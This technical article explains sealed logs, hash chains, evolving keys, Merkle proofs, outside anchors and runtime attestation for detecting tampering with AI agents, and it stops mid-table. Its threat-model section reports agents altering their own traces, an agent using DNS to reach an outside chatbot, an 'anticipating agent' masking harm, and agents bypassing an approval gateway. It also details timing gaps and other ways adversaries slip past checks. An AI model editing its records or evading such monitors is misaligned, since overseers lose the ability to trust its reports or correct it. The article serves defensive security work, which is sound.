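# Sealed Logs and Runtime Continuity Checks for Detecting Tampering with AI Agents

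## What are sealed logs and runtime continuity checks?

A sealed log is a record of a computer system's activity whose entries carry cryptographic codes that let a checker detect whether anyone has later edited or removed an entry. A runtime continuity check tests, repeatedly or cumulatively over a run, whether the software and hardware doing the work are still the ones verified at the start. Security engineers developed both for ordinary computers. They now matter for AI agents (language models that act through tools over many steps) because an agent may work for minutes or days with little supervision, and the people responsible for it learn most of what it did from a log.

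Running an agent again is no substitute for a log of what it did, because the second run may go differently. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out in *AI Identity* that the same model can give different outputs on the same inputs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists auditability among its principles for agents, meaning that authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's actions while it runs and afterwards. Its guidance is for developers to log inputs, tool calls, outputs and reasoning, including the plans an agent rejected, and for the organisations that deploy agents to protect those logs and make tampering evident.

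Suppose an agent processes a company's invoices from 10:00 to 11:00 one morning. It reads each invoice, looks up the supplier's bank details with a tool, and prepares a payment. Its log gains one entry a minute, from entry 1 at 10:01 to entry 60 at 11:00. At 10:37 someone replaces the lookup tool's configuration file, so that the tool queries a different database. At 11:30, after the run has ended, someone deletes entry 38, the first entry after the replacement. No single check is built to catch both the replacement, which changed what the agent was running on while it worked, and the deletion, which changed the record afterward.

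### One step of a run

A harness is the program that turns a language model into an agent. The AI developer Anthropic defines it as the system that processes inputs, orchestrates tool calls and returns results. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's software-development agent, as a loop around the model.

One pass through that loop in the invoice run goes roughly like this. The harness assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, the conversation so far and the text of the next invoice, and sends it to the model. The model replies with text, which may be a message for the user or a request to run a tool, in this case to look up supplier 118. The model cannot reach the supplier database, so the harness runs the tool. It then writes an entry in the log, adds the result to the conversation and sends the longer prompt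 back to the model, which may now request a payment. One turn of conversation with a user can involve hundreds of tool calls, according to OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*.

Every message between the model and its tools therefore passes through the harness, which runs the tools and usually writes the log too. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of agent records, starts from this arrangement, in which no second party confirms what the log says happened.

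The contents of a log entry vary by product. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a common format. It is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet. The format has entries for user messages, model messages, tool calls, tool results, reasoning and system events, with timestamps and identifiers that link each tool result to the call that produced it. Such a log is one kind of telemetry, the data that a running system reports about itself.

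The runtime is everything the agent runs on: the harness, configuration, model, operating system and hardware. Some of these parts are much easier to change than others. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish the trained model, which stays the same until somebody retrains it, from the configuration that makes it a particular agent: its system prompt (the standing instructions), the tools it may call and the credentials it holds. An attacker can subvert the instructions, steal the credentials or abuse the tools without touching the model. The file that someone replaces at 10:37 is part of this configuration, so replacing it changes neither the model nor the harness's code.

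### From hashes to seals

A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short, fixed-length output that serves as a fingerprint. *Cryptographic hash function*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives two properties: it is infeasible to find an input that produces a chosen output, or to find two different inputs that produce the same output. Changing 1,200 to 7,200 in the line "invoice 2041, pay 1,200 euros" produces a hash that looks unrelated to the original. But anyone can compute a hash, so a person who edits a log entry can also replace its hash if the two are stored together.

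A keyed authentication code, or message authentication code (MAC), is a checksum that depends on both the data and a secret key shared by the writer and the checker. According to NIST's *message authentication code (MAC)*, it detects both intentional and accidental changes. If the harness shares a key with the company's auditor, an intruder without the key can alter the payment amount but cannot produce a matching code. The auditor could forge one, because the same key is used to create and check codes.

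A digital signature lets the auditor verify entry 38 without being able to forge entries. The signer uses a private key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. NIST's *digital signature* lists three services: proof of origin, proof of integrity, and non-repudiation, which means the signer cannot credibly deny having signed. But if the private key is stored in the harness, whoever controls the harness can sign anything.

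A seal is a hash, keyed code or signature computed over log entries so that later changes can be detected. To reveal a deletion, it has to link the entries to one another. If the harness signed each of the sixty entries separately, the fifty-nine signatures remaining after 11:30 would all still verify. In a hash chain, each entry's hash also covers the previous entry's hash, so deleting entry 38 breaks the chain at that point.

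A sealed log is tamper-evident, meaning that changes to it can be detected. No seal can make a log tamper-proof, which would mean that changes are impossible. A person with write access to the disk can still delete entry 38, and the seal does not restore it. Access controls on the log file provide tamper resistance, which NIST's *Tamper resistant* defines as making alterations difficult, costly or both.

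People who write requirements often don't distinguish between these words. Birkholz and colleagues quote the payment-card industry's security standard, which calls for "tamper-proof audit trails", but they classify this as a demand for tamper-evidence. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) examines the common claim "Our logs are complete and tamper-proof" and lists the evidence an auditor would need to test it, including signatures, a hash chain and a checkpoint held by another party. But according to Zhao, no evidence can establish that logs are "tamper-proof".

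### Attestation and continuity

Seals protect the record, while the basic tool for checking the runtime is attestation, which is signed evidence, usually rooted in hardware, of what software a machine is running. In the IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a machine produces evidence about itself, a verifier checks that evidence against a policy, and a third party uses the result to decide whether to trust the machine. For example, a hospital system might refuse to send patient records to a server that the verifier hasn't approved.

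Much of the evidence consists of measurements, which are hashes of code or configuration that the verifier compares with expected values. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) applies the same kind of comparison to the parts of an agent. Before the agent acts, a check compares the running model, its tool's code and a hash of its system prompt with the approved versions. If any of them doesn't match, the check stops the agent before the harness calls the model. If the invoice company had made this comparison once, at 10:00, everything would have matched.

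Spina, Warner and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments*, see this as the main gap in current practice: most systems verify a machine when it boots and assume that the verified state lasts. Their draft, which the US research organisation MITRE (2026) released for public comment in July, covers software inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a processor-protected area whose memory the host's operator should be unable to read or change. It sorts the evidence into three layers:

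- Platform evidence establishes that the TEE is genuine and runs known firmware.
- Image evidence, which the system gathers at boot and when packaged applications start or stop, establishes that the loaded software is the intended software.
- Runtime evidence bears on whether the system has stayed uncompromised since boot, and the system gathers it again and again, by default every 60 seconds.

The runtime layer is an example of a continuity check, which is a repeated or cumulative check that a run has stayed unaltered and unbroken since somebody first verified it. The invoice run would get about sixty rounds of measurement at the default interval, compared with one for a boot-time check.

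### Four questions about the same run

Someone who reports that a log "checks out" could mean that the log hasn't changed since the harness wrote it, that it is complete, that its entries are true, or that the runtime stayed the same. Any one of these can be true while another is false.

A seal is used to check a log's integrity, meaning whether the log has changed since it was sealed. NIST's *Integrity authentication* defines the term as assurance that data has not changed since somebody created a code or signature for it. If the harness writes entry 38 at 10:38 but seals the whole log only at 11:00, the seal won't reveal an edit made at 10:50, because it covers the edited text.

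Completeness means that every relevant event is in the log. Dai and colleagues give an example of an incomplete log from SWE-agent, a widely used harness for coding agents that accepts one tool call per turn. When a model sends three calls at once, SWE-agent rejects them and tells the model to send just one. The saved log omits both the rejected message and the rejection. Every entry in the log is accurate, and a reader can't tell that anything is missing. A seal over the log would still verify, because nobody removed anything after the harness wrote it.

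Even an intact and complete log can contain false entries. Zhao borrows a distinction from financial auditing between completeness (every event is on the books) and occurrence (the events on the books took place). Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends its transcript by saying it has booked the flight. The outcome depends on whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. Sealing the transcript preserves the agent's statement exactly but doesn't show whether the reservation exists. In the invoice run, an entry recording a payment of 1,200 euros may likewise be intact and still disagree with the bank's statement.

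The remaining question, whether the runtime stayed the same, concerns the machine, which may have changed even if the log is intact. From 10:37 on, the harness may accurately record everything the altered lookup tool returned. Evidence about the runtime can also help show that a log is accurate. Birkholz and colleagues want assurance that a recorded conversation is the one that took place, and they plan to use attestation for evidence of how the recording was made. That helps against a doctored harness but not against the SWE-agent gap. Dai and colleagues found that gap in the software as released, so passing every continuity check would only have confirmed that the faulty harness was running throughout.

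### Which check catches which event

The table lists the two events of the invoice run against four sources of evidence. The last is an independent record of the run from a process outside the harness's control.

| Evidence | File replaced at 10:37 | Entry 38 deleted at 11:30 |
|---|---|---|
| Seal on the log | No | Yes, if the culprit cannot make a new seal |
| One attestation at 10:00 | No | No |
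| Continuity check from 10:00 to 11:00 | Yes, if it measures that file | No |
| Independent record | Only if it covers file changes | Yes, if it covers the events in entry 38 |

The seal is meant to detect the deletion, but someone who holds the signing key could remove entry 38 and reseal the other fifty-nine. The usual defense is an outside anchor, a copy of the latest seal held by a party that the log's keeper does not control. The seal does not reveal the replaced file, because the harness seals entries 38 to 60 as it sealed the earlier ones, and they all verify. A reader could spot the change in the log only if the harness had recorded the file's hash during the run.

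The continuity check is meant to detect the replaced file, but it stops when the run ends. By 11:30 the log is a stored file that runtime checks no longer monitor.

Whether the check detects the replacement depends on what it measures. Spina and colleagues require operators to define the set of measured software explicitly. The general runtime evidence in their draft covers the core of the operating system, newly loaded programs, new processes and outgoing network connections, but not a tool's configuration file. To detect the 10:37 event directly, the operator has to add the file to the measured set and measure it again during the run. Otherwise, if the new file sends the lookup tool to a server outside the approved list, the check on outgoing connections should raise an alert the first time the agent looks up a supplier, but it won't if the new database is on an approved server.

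## Who could tamper with an agent's run, and at what point?

If a clerk who can write to the log folder but cannot use the signing key deletes entry 38, the chain breaks and a checker would notice. The server's administrator can use the key, so they could reseal the remaining entries and hide the deletion.

A threat model states what an adversary can and cannot do. For a sealed log, it matters most whether the adversary controls the log file, the sealing key, the operating system or the hardware. Someone who controls the operating system can usually write to the log and use any key available to programs on the machine, and someone who owns the hardware can usually take over the operating system. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to limit this control by keeping the machine's owner out of part of its memory.

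### What each party controls

**An intruder with stolen credentials** can do whatever their owner could. *Right to History* (2026) describes a trusted program that stands between agents and the machine and logs the agents' actions. The paper divides adversaries by privilege. Those without special privileges can reach the log only through the trusted program's interface, and the design aims to stop them completely. Those with root access (full administrative control of the operating system) can stop the program, change the stored log directly and recompute its hashes. The design's threat model excludes them. At the invoice company, an intruder with a clerk's password might replace the lookup tool's file and collect the payments, but the log would still show the new bank details. With the administrator's password, the intruder could also remove those details from the log.

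One adversary that Spina and colleagues consider is an insider who uses software deployment credentials to load compromised programs. To defend against this, they let the platform's vendor set the expected hashes for the operating system and the monitoring software, so that no customer account can override them. Customers still set the expected hashes for their own applications, so an intruder who can edit those hashes could approve the altered lookup tool.

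**The agent itself** works through tools that often run with the harness's own permissions. On a conventional operating system, administrators can set a log file so that programs can add to it but not overwrite it. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most agents instead keep a simple text log without that protection, which a malicious tool or add-on can overwrite. An agent might also benefit from hiding an action its supervisors would object to. In *LLM Agents Can Easily Tamper With Their Own Traces*, Qin, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) found that agents with write access to their own records altered them, sometimes without being asked.

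In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, Rein (2026) of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argued in October that anyone who regards an agent as a possible adversary should treat its transcripts, reasoning and actions as untrusted input. The systems that record and display them would then be security-critical, because monitoring helps only if the agent cannot subvert it.

So far, agents seem to have hidden little of what they did. AI systems that recently broke into other companies' systems left a great deal of evidence in reasoning traces, logs and other telemetry. Rein points to an OpenAI case in which an agent used DNS, the internet's address-lookup system, to reach an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring flagged the behavior within 15 minutes, a person began a review three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the run 2.5 hours after that. This is some reassurance about current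 models, but people can only study the incidents that somebody noticed, which would not include those where an agent hid its actions well.

An agent can also mislead investigators without touching the log. Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026) describe in *HANSARD* an "anticipating agent" that expects an investigation and gives innocent-sounding reasons for what it does. They think its most effective strategy is to spread a harmful act over several interchangeable agents, so that removing any one of them would not have prevented the harm. The log's seal still correctly verifies, because nobody has changed the log.

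**A faulty or dishonest harness** controls what goes into each entry before it is sealed, and it often holds the sealing key as well. The damage can be accidental, as in the SWE-agent log that left out rejected messages, or deliberate, for example to hide failures from the customer who pays for the harness. Sardianos and colleagues call a dishonest harness a colluding recorder, which can omit, reorder or invent entries. They conclude that no mechanism can defeat it inside one trust domain, meaning a set of systems under one party's control. A designer can at most make its log conflict with a record from another domain.

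**The operator** is the organisation that runs the agent, here the invoice company. It controls the harness, the configuration, the operating system and usually both the log and its key. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* makes the deploying organisation responsible for protecting logs, so the party with the most access also guards the record. This becomes a problem in a dispute. If supplier 118 complains that its money went to the wrong account, the company would benefit from a log showing that the supplier had requested the change of account.

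*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) says that companies' current agent monitoring products don't address this problem because they assume that the same party writes and reads the log. An operator could also keep two versions of the log that share the same beginning, and show one to the supplier's auditor and the other to its own insurer. Each version would pass verification, and only comparing them would reveal the fork.

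*Notarized Agents* (2026) assumes a stronger adversary on the operator's side, one that may control the agent, the runtime, the network path and all of the operator's telemetry. The design relies instead on the services the agent calls, each of which holds its own signing key. In the invoice run, the bank would sign a receipt for every payment order it received. If every service colludes with the operator, the design cannot detect what they fabricate.

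**The cloud or hardware provider** owns the computer that the operator rents. Spina and colleagues assume that a malicious insider there has full control of the host's operating system, the network, the disks and the hypervisor (the layer that runs several customers' virtual machines on one computer). This insider can start and stop machines and read any unencrypted memory outside the TEE. On an ordinary rented server, that includes the memory where the harness keeps its sealing key. An insider might want one customer's data, or a way to redirect many customers' payments at once. Another customer on the same computer is a weaker adversary who can try to infer secrets from the behavior of the shared processor.

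The TEE should keep both of them out, with some exceptions. Undiscovered leaks through the shared processor remain a risk. Spina and colleagues leave physical attacks on the chip to the provider's own security controls, which are little help if the provider is the suspect. They do not list the chip's maker as an adversary, since its keys sign the evidence on which everything else depends.

**The party that keeps or checks the log** may be an auditor, a storage company or a piece of software. A keeper with the only copy can withhold or delete it. A checker can mislead people who act on its verdict without looking at the evidence. In the MITRE framework, a component called the appraiser compares measurements with expected values. Spina and colleagues acknowledge that a tampered appraiser could sign false passes "with full authority", and they recommend measuring the appraiser's own settings.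 But their design keeps the raw evidence inside the protected area, for privacy and to save bandwidth, so an outsider who doubts a verdict cannot simply repeat the appraisal.

A separate component, the publisher, sends out the verdicts. A dishonest publisher might withhold a failing verdict or resend an old passing one, but it cannot forge the TEE's signatures. If it sends nothing before a set deadline, the recipient stops trusting the machine. The framework recommends a deadline of twice the reporting interval, which is two minutes at the default setting. Under the framework, the verdicts also go into a public log, which anyone can compare with what the publisher sent.

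### When tampering can happen

Tampering **before the run** can defeat every later comparison. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) collects recent supply-chain incidents, in which attackers reached users through software the users had chosen to install. A package called postmark-mcp had 15 clean releases before one that leaked email. Users downloaded backdoored builds of LiteLLM, a library that connects programs to language models, about 47,000 times in the three hours they were available. If the invoice company installs a build like that and records its hash as the approved value, every measurement that morning will match the approved value.

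**When an entry is written**, an adversary can put false information in it and let the harness seal it. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore divide a log at the time an adversary takes over the machine. A sealing system can protect entries from before that time, but it cannot guarantee that anything the machine writes afterward is true. Frequent outside anchors shorten the exposed period but do not eliminate it.

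An intruder can tamper with entries recorded **between two checks**. Suppose the company sends an outside anchor every ten minutes, and an intruder gains root access and the signing key just after entry 37. The 10:30 anchor fixes entries 1 to 30. The intruder can still rewrite entries 31 to 37, reseal them and add invented ones, and the 10:40 anchor will cover the forged version. Bindschaedler and colleagues assume one anchor per 100 events when they estimate the overhead of anchoring. At that spacing, the sixty-entry invoice run would end before the first anchor unless the system also sent one at the end of the run.

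Runtime measurements leave a similar gap. If a check hashes the lookup tool's file once a minute, somebody could replace the file five seconds after one check and restore it five seconds before the next. Both hashes would match, but a payment made in those fifty seconds would go to the wrong account.

**After the run**, the adversary has more time and better information. By 11:30 the culprit knows which entry is incriminating, and a month later may know what the investigators have asked for. An adversary who controls the log may not need to alter it. Sardianos and colleagues include one who waits for the organisation to delete the evidence when the retention period ends.

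**A restart** is less obvious as a point of attack. Many harnesses save checkpoints, copies of a run's state from which it can resume after a crash or a mistake. Restoring one returns the agent to an earlier state, but the outside world stays as it was. *ACRFence* (2026) considers two ways to exploit this:

- An outsider, such as a malicious service that the agent uses, causes a crash just after an irreversible action. The harness restores the checkpoint and the agent, with no memory of having acted, does it again.
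- An insider with access to the rewind feature returns the agent to a moment just after someone granted it a single-use approval. The agent holds the approval again and doesn't know that it has already used it.

For the invoice company, the first could mean paying supplier 118 twice. *ACRFence* reports experiments using the coding harness Claude Code with the model Qwen3-32B. All ten trials with a restored checkpoint produced duplicates, while none of the ten trials without one did. The comparison identifies the restore as the cause, but ten trials in one setup cannot establish how common the problem is. The model also composes the repeated request afresh, so it may differ slightly from the original, and a bank that looks for exact duplicates could miss it.

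A partial restore creates a different mismatch. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) demonstrates that a rollback can bring back old files but leave in force a newer approval that was given to a later version of them. The checkpoint and the approval are both genuine, so a seal on either would verify. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with long-term memory, found that only 27 of the 435 works it covered offered any rollback mechanism, and it calls rollback the least studied operation.

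The MITRE framework requires a verifier to discard all earlier trust in a machine after a reboot or crash recovery and begin again with a complete attestation. But a harness can rewind an agent while the machine underneath keeps running, in which case the rule does not apply.

### What an adversary would change

Measurement suits **code** best, because a program file has a known correct hash. But harnesses often use languages such as Python, which can load or generate code during a run, and Spina and colleagues warn that measuring files may not capture this code. They also describe hooks, which divert a function in the operating system's kernel without changing the tables that basic integrity checks examine.

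**Configuration** is smaller and people change it more often. The MITRE framework calls for hashing system prompts, filter rules and safety policies when the software loads them. This check would reveal a substitution made overnight, but not the one made at 10:37.

**Model weights**, the numbers a model learns in training, determine its behavior, so an adversary who alters them can change what the agent does while its code and prompts stay the same. A weight file can exceed 100 gigabytes, so hashing it at every start would take too long. Spina and colleagues recommend authenticated encryption instead. The machine has to decrypt the file anyway, and decryption fails if anyone has altered the encrypted copy.

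**Stored memory** is the notes and other state that an agent keeps between sessions. It is supposed to change, so it is hard to say what its correct hash would be. An adversary who adds a note that supplier 118 has a new account might influence payments for months. A backup helps only if the adversary cannot reach it. In tests of eight attacks, *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026) found that backups in protected storage restored the original files exactly every time, but that an attack also destroyed backups within the compromised agent's reach. Each successful restore also erased the one legitimate update that the testers had made since the backup.

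**The clock** matters because people use logs to establish when things happened. A hash chain fixes the order of entries but not their times, so an administrator who sets the clock back can make an approval appear to precede a payment. Systems also use clocks to check whether evidence is fresh. Kodathala's gateway accepts a user's signed message only within 300 seconds of its timestamp, and adds a single-use number to prevent anyone from resending the message within that window. The MITRE framework gives every verdict a counter that only rises. An outside anchor can supply a time that the host cannot set. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' system, the blockchain that stores the anchor adds its own timestamp, which proves that the entries existed by then.

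**The log** is the last target, and an adversary may edit, delete, reorder or fork it. All six targets belong to the runtime or the record. An invoice written to mislead the model changes none of them, so it is a separate problem.

### Two threat models compared

Kodathala's aiAuthZ is a gateway that runs on a separate machine from the agent, approves or refuses each tool call, and adds the decision to a hash chain. It treats everything on the agent's machine as untrusted, including the harness and every document the model reads, but trusts the gateway's machine and master encryption key. Spina and colleagues instead trust the processor. They assume that whoever runs the host may be hostile, and they keep checking the software that runs inside the processor's protected area.

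Kodathala writes that a compromised gateway machine defeats the design, and that an outside party must hold the chain's latest hash for anyone to detect that a person with full privileges has rewritten the entire audit database. Without that outside copy, the privileged person can alter one decision, recalculate each hash that follows it, and leave a chain as consistent as the original.

If the gateway ran inside a TEE, the cloud provider's staff could no longer easily do this, but the TEE would offer less protection against the company's own database administrator. The MITRE framework's residual risks include attacks that alter data without altering how a program runs, such as changing a flag that marks a user as an administrator. Its runtime sensors do not react to these attacks. Rewriting rows through the database's normal functions appears to be the same kind of event. The company therefore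 needs an outside anchor to expose tampering by its own administrator under either set of assumptions.

Neither design helps if the agent can bypass it. When Kodathala tested two agent runtimes with their built-in shell, file and web tools still switched on, the model used those tools to perform the sensitive action without calling the gateway, so the gateway's log was empty.

### The least that could expose each adversary

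The table lists the weakest mechanism, meaning the one that demands the least extra machinery or outside help, that could expose each adversary's tampering.

| Adversary | Weakest mechanism that could expose it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder with an ordinary account | Sealed hash chain for the log; repeated measurement for configuration | Fails if the account can use the sealing key or edit the expected hashes |
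| Intruder with root access | Outside anchor | Does not protect entries written since the last anchor |
| The agent | Sealed hash chain | Fails if the agent can use the key |
| Faulty or dishonest harness | Independent record | Reveals only events that the other record covers |
| Operator | Outside anchor for rewritten entries; independent record for false ones | Fails if the outside parties collude |
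| Cloud provider | Attestation rooted in the processor | Fails if the provider can break into the TEE |
| Hardware maker | Independent record from another maker's machine | Covers what the agent did, not what the chip did |
| Keeper of the log | Outside anchor | Reveals a change but cannot restore the entries |
| Checker of the log or runtime | Second checker with the same evidence | Impossible if the first checker keeps the evidence private |

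## How does sealing make later changes to a log visible?

The simplest seal that can expose the deletion of entry 38 is a hash chain. For every entry, the harness hashes three things joined end to end: the previous entry's hash, the entry's number and the entry's text. As a formula,

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ || i || mᵢ)

where H is the hash function, mᵢ is the text of entry i and the double bars stand for joining. The chain begins from an agreed value h₀, such as a row of zeros, and the harness stores each hash beside its entry. Around the deletion, the invoice log holds these values:

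- Entry 37: h₃₇ = H(h₃₆ || 37 || m₃₇)
- Entry 38: h₃₈ = H(h₃₇ || 38 || m₃₈)
- Entry 39: h₃₉ = H(h₃₈ || 39 || m₃₉)

After the culprit removes entry 38, a checker starts at h₀ and recomputes every hash. Entries 1 to 37 all match, but the next entry is numbered 39, which leaves a gap. If the culprit has renumbered it as 38, the checker computes H(h₃₇ || 38 || m₃₉), which doesn't match the old value of h₃₉ stored in the file. Either the gap or the mismatch shows that someone interfered with the log right after entry 37. If a backup copy of entry 38 turns up, the checker can test it, because only the original text reproduces the recorded h₃₉.

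Kodathala's aiAuthZ gateway uses nearly the same formula for its record of approved and refused tool calls. Each row also stores the previous row's hash, so the verifier can identify the type of break: a gap in the numbering, a mismatch with the previous row, or contents that no longer match the row's own hash. Changing 1,200 euros to 7,200 inside a row would cause the third type.

A forged insertion is harder to spot by eye. *AuditWeave* (2026), which describes an evidence log for AI-assisted data work, considers an attacker who inserts an entry with the correct previous hash. The forged entry looks valid, but the genuine entry after it still contains the hash of the entry that originally came before it, so the chain breaks there.

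Sealing requires the harness and the checker to hash exactly the same bytes. If two copies of a payment record list the amount and the supplier in different orders, they mean the same thing but have unrelated hashes. Brömme (2026), in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, warns that two systems could hash different bytes for what should be the same event. Designers therefore choose a canonical form, with fixed rules for details such as field order and number format, and convert each entry to it before hashing.

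### Rewriting the whole chain

A plain hash chain uses no secret, so someone who can rewrite the whole file can delete entry 38, renumber the twenty-two entries after it and recompute their hashes in well under a second. The result is a valid chain of fifty-nine entries.

A keyed code on each entry makes it harder to change a log unnoticed. *BioFirewall* (Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) describes a system that screens AI-planned genome edits and supports both plain and keyed chains for its log. The plain chain exposes accidental damage and tampering by people without special privileges. The keyed chain also exposes tampering by someone who can write to the log's storage but doesn't have the key.

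If the key never changes, though, a culprit who steals it once, at 11:30, can recompute every code back to entry 1, including codes that the harness computed more than an hour before the theft.

### Keys that change after every entry

The harness can limit the damage by replacing its key after each entry. It begins with a key K₁ that it shares with the auditor. It seals entry 1 with K₁, computes the next key by hashing the current one, and erases K₁. In general,

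Kᵢ₊₁ = H(Kᵢ)

Because reversing a hash is infeasible, someone who finds K₃₈ can derive K₃₉ but not K₃₇. The auditor keeps K₁ on another machine and can derive every key from it. The cryptographers Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee named the resulting property forward integrity, and Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey published a logging scheme with evolving keys in 1999.

Suppose an intruder takes over the machine just before the harness seals entry 38. The machine holds K₃₈ and no earlier key.

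| What the intruder tries | Does it work? |
|---|---|
| Invent entry 38 and later entries | Yes, because K₃₈ leads to all later keys |
| Change the text of entry 20 | No, that takes K₂₀ |
| Delete entry 20 and move the later entries up | No, the moved entries need codes made with erased keys |
| Cut off entries 30 to 37 and stop there | Yes, if the file stores a separate code for each entry |
| Cut off entries 30 to 37 and write a new entry 30 | No, that takes K₃₀ |

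The culprit in the invoice case arrives later, at 11:30, when the machine holds K₆₁. If the culprit deleted only entry 38, this would leave a visible break that the culprit could not repair. If the culprit deleted entries 38 to 60, the remaining thirty-seven entries would have valid codes, and the run would appear to have ended at 10:37.

The scheme depends on the harness permanently erasing its old keys. In *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025) assume that nobody can recover a value once Nitro, their sealed logger for operating systems, has overwritten it. A snapshot of the machine taken at 10:00 would violate that assumption, because it would contain K₁.

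How often the key changes also matters. *CUSTOS* (Paccagnella, Datta and colleagues, 2020) points out that many schemes replace the key only once per batch of entries to save time. If the harness changed its key every ten entries, an intruder arriving after entry 37 would find the key for entries 31 to 40 and could rewrite 31 to 37.

Whoever holds K₁ can forge the entire log, so evolving keys don't settle disputes with outsiders. Kodathala concedes that the keyed codes aiAuthZ uses to identify users have a similar limit, since they prove authenticity to the operator but not to an outside adjudicator who distrusts the operator. Supplier 118 would have good reason to want digital signatures instead. Paccagnella and colleagues found that creating a new signature or key for every event takes too much computation for operating-system logs, which can grow by hundreds of thousands of events a second.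 An agent that writes one entry a minute can easily do this for each one.

### Proving one entry without showing the rest

To check a hash chain, an auditor needs every entry, or at least a hash of every entry. That is a lot of data for a long log, and the company may not want to show one supplier's auditor what it pays other suppliers.

A Merkle tree solves both problems. The harness hashes each entry, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. It repeats this with the results until one hash, called the root, remains. Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach applied such trees to tamper-evident logs in 2009.

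To prove that entry 6 is in a log of eight entries, the company gives the auditor the entry and an inclusion proof, which consists of three hashes: the hash of entry 5, the hash covering entries 7 and 8, and the hash covering entries 1 to 4. The auditor hashes entry 6, hashes the result together with the hash of entry 5, and continues up the tree in the same way. If the final result equals the root, entry 6 was in the log when the harness computed that root. Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to the proof, so a log of a million entries needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each.

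A consistency proof shows that a longer log begins with an unaltered copy of a shorter one. Suppose the auditor noted the root when the log had four entries, and now receives the root for all eight. The company supplies the hash covering entries 5 to 8. The auditor appends this hash to the old root, hashes the combination and compares the result with the new root. If they match, nobody has changed the first four entries. Less convenient sizes, such as thirty and sixty entries, require several hashes, but the proof remains short.

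Bindschaedler and colleagues combine a chain with trees in Agent Flight Recorder, a logger for agents that make thousands of tool calls. It links every event to the one before and builds a tree over each batch of 100 events. It then joins the batch's root, Mₜ, to the value for the previous batch:

Rₜ = H(Mₜ || Rₜ₋₁)

If someone deletes a whole batch, the next batch's link no longer matches the batch before it. The recorder can also encrypt each event's contents under a separate key, so the company can open three events out of a thousand for an auditor. But it derives those keys from a batch key, so an auditor who obtains the batch key, for example through a subpoena, can read the whole batch.

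Both kinds of proof are only as trustworthy as the root the auditor checks them against, because someone who has rebuilt the whole tree can produce valid proofs for the new root.

### A log that stops early

Cutting entries off the end of a log, known as truncation, is the easiest way to defeat a chain. This works because, as Ali and colleagues write, "every prefix of a valid chain is itself a valid chain". If the culprit deletes entries 38 to 60, the remaining hashes verify, and the log looks as if the agent crashed at 10:37.

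Some systems with evolving keys also have this weakness. Zhao and colleagues show that an intruder can always truncate the logs of KennyLoggings, an earlier system that stores its codes unencrypted beside the entries. The intruder deletes the latest entries and presents an older code as the current one.

Another earlier system, QuickLog2, avoids this by keeping one running code for the whole log. After each entry, it mixes the new entry's code into the running code and overwrites the old value. A culprit who arrives at 11:30 finds the running code for sixty entries and cannot recover the earlier one for thirty-seven. But a mismatch shows only that the log has changed, not where. Nitro therefore also saves an encrypted copy of the running code from time to time, so the auditor can find the last point up to which the log is intact.

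A running code helps reveal changes made by an intruder who gains access after the log entries were written, but the company itself can still alter them undetected if it kept a copy of the starting key.

### Outside anchors

To detect truncation or a complete rewrite by the company, the auditor needs something the company cannot change. Suppose the harness sends h₆₀ and the number 60 to an outside party at 11:00. A chain rewritten at 11:30 will end in a different hash, and a shortened chain will also have too few entries. The outside party doesn't need to see any invoices, since the hash reveals nothing useful about them.

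The outside party could be a **trusted timestamp authority**. Under the standard RFC 3161, the company sends the authority a hash and receives a signed token with the time the authority received it. If the culprit discards the token and requests a new one for the altered log, the new token will show a time after 11:30, which is hard to explain for a run that ended at 11:00. But the authority signs any hash it receives, so a company that planned ahead could have had two different logs stamped at 11:00.

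A **transparency log** is a public Merkle tree that accepts new entries and should never change old ones. Engineers developed the best-known example, Certificate Transparency, after attackers compromised an issuer of website certificates in 2011. Issuers submit their certificates to the log, and independent monitors use consistency proofs to check that nobody has changed or removed old entries. An agent's operator could submit the latest hash of the agent's log to a similar service.

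A **public blockchain** is a ledger that many computers maintain together, so that no single party can rewrite it. At the end of each batch, Agent Flight Recorder adds a 32-byte value to such a ledger, along with a link to the previous value. The events stay with the company.

Publishing hashes is older than blockchains. Timestamping services have printed them in newspapers, which also exist in too many copies for anyone to alter.

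#### Split views

An anchor may also reveal that the company has shown its insurer one version of the log and supplier 118's auditor another. The insurer and the auditor could discover the discrepancy by comparing their latest hashes for the same number of entries, but they may never do so because neither has reason to suspect that another version exists.

If all anchors are published in one public place, conflicting anchors can be found without people having to compare their own copies. In Agent Flight Recorder's design, a recorder can have only one valid anchor for each batch number. If a second appears, the first counts and the second is evidence of misbehavior. The company could still publish its second version under another identity, so the auditor has to know in advance which blockchain account belongs to the recorder.

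A transparency log's operator could show different trees to different visitors. Monitors can detect this if they exchange the roots they have seen, because no valid consistency proof exists between two trees that have diverged.

The table compares what each kind of anchor requires. One kind is a signed summary, a periodic file of hashes that the log's operator signs and delivers. Amazon's cloud service produces these summaries for its customers' activity logs, so a customer in a dispute with Amazon would have to trust Amazon's signature.

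| Anchor | What one must trust | What the parties agree on beforehand | When it exposes a split view |
|---|---|---|---|
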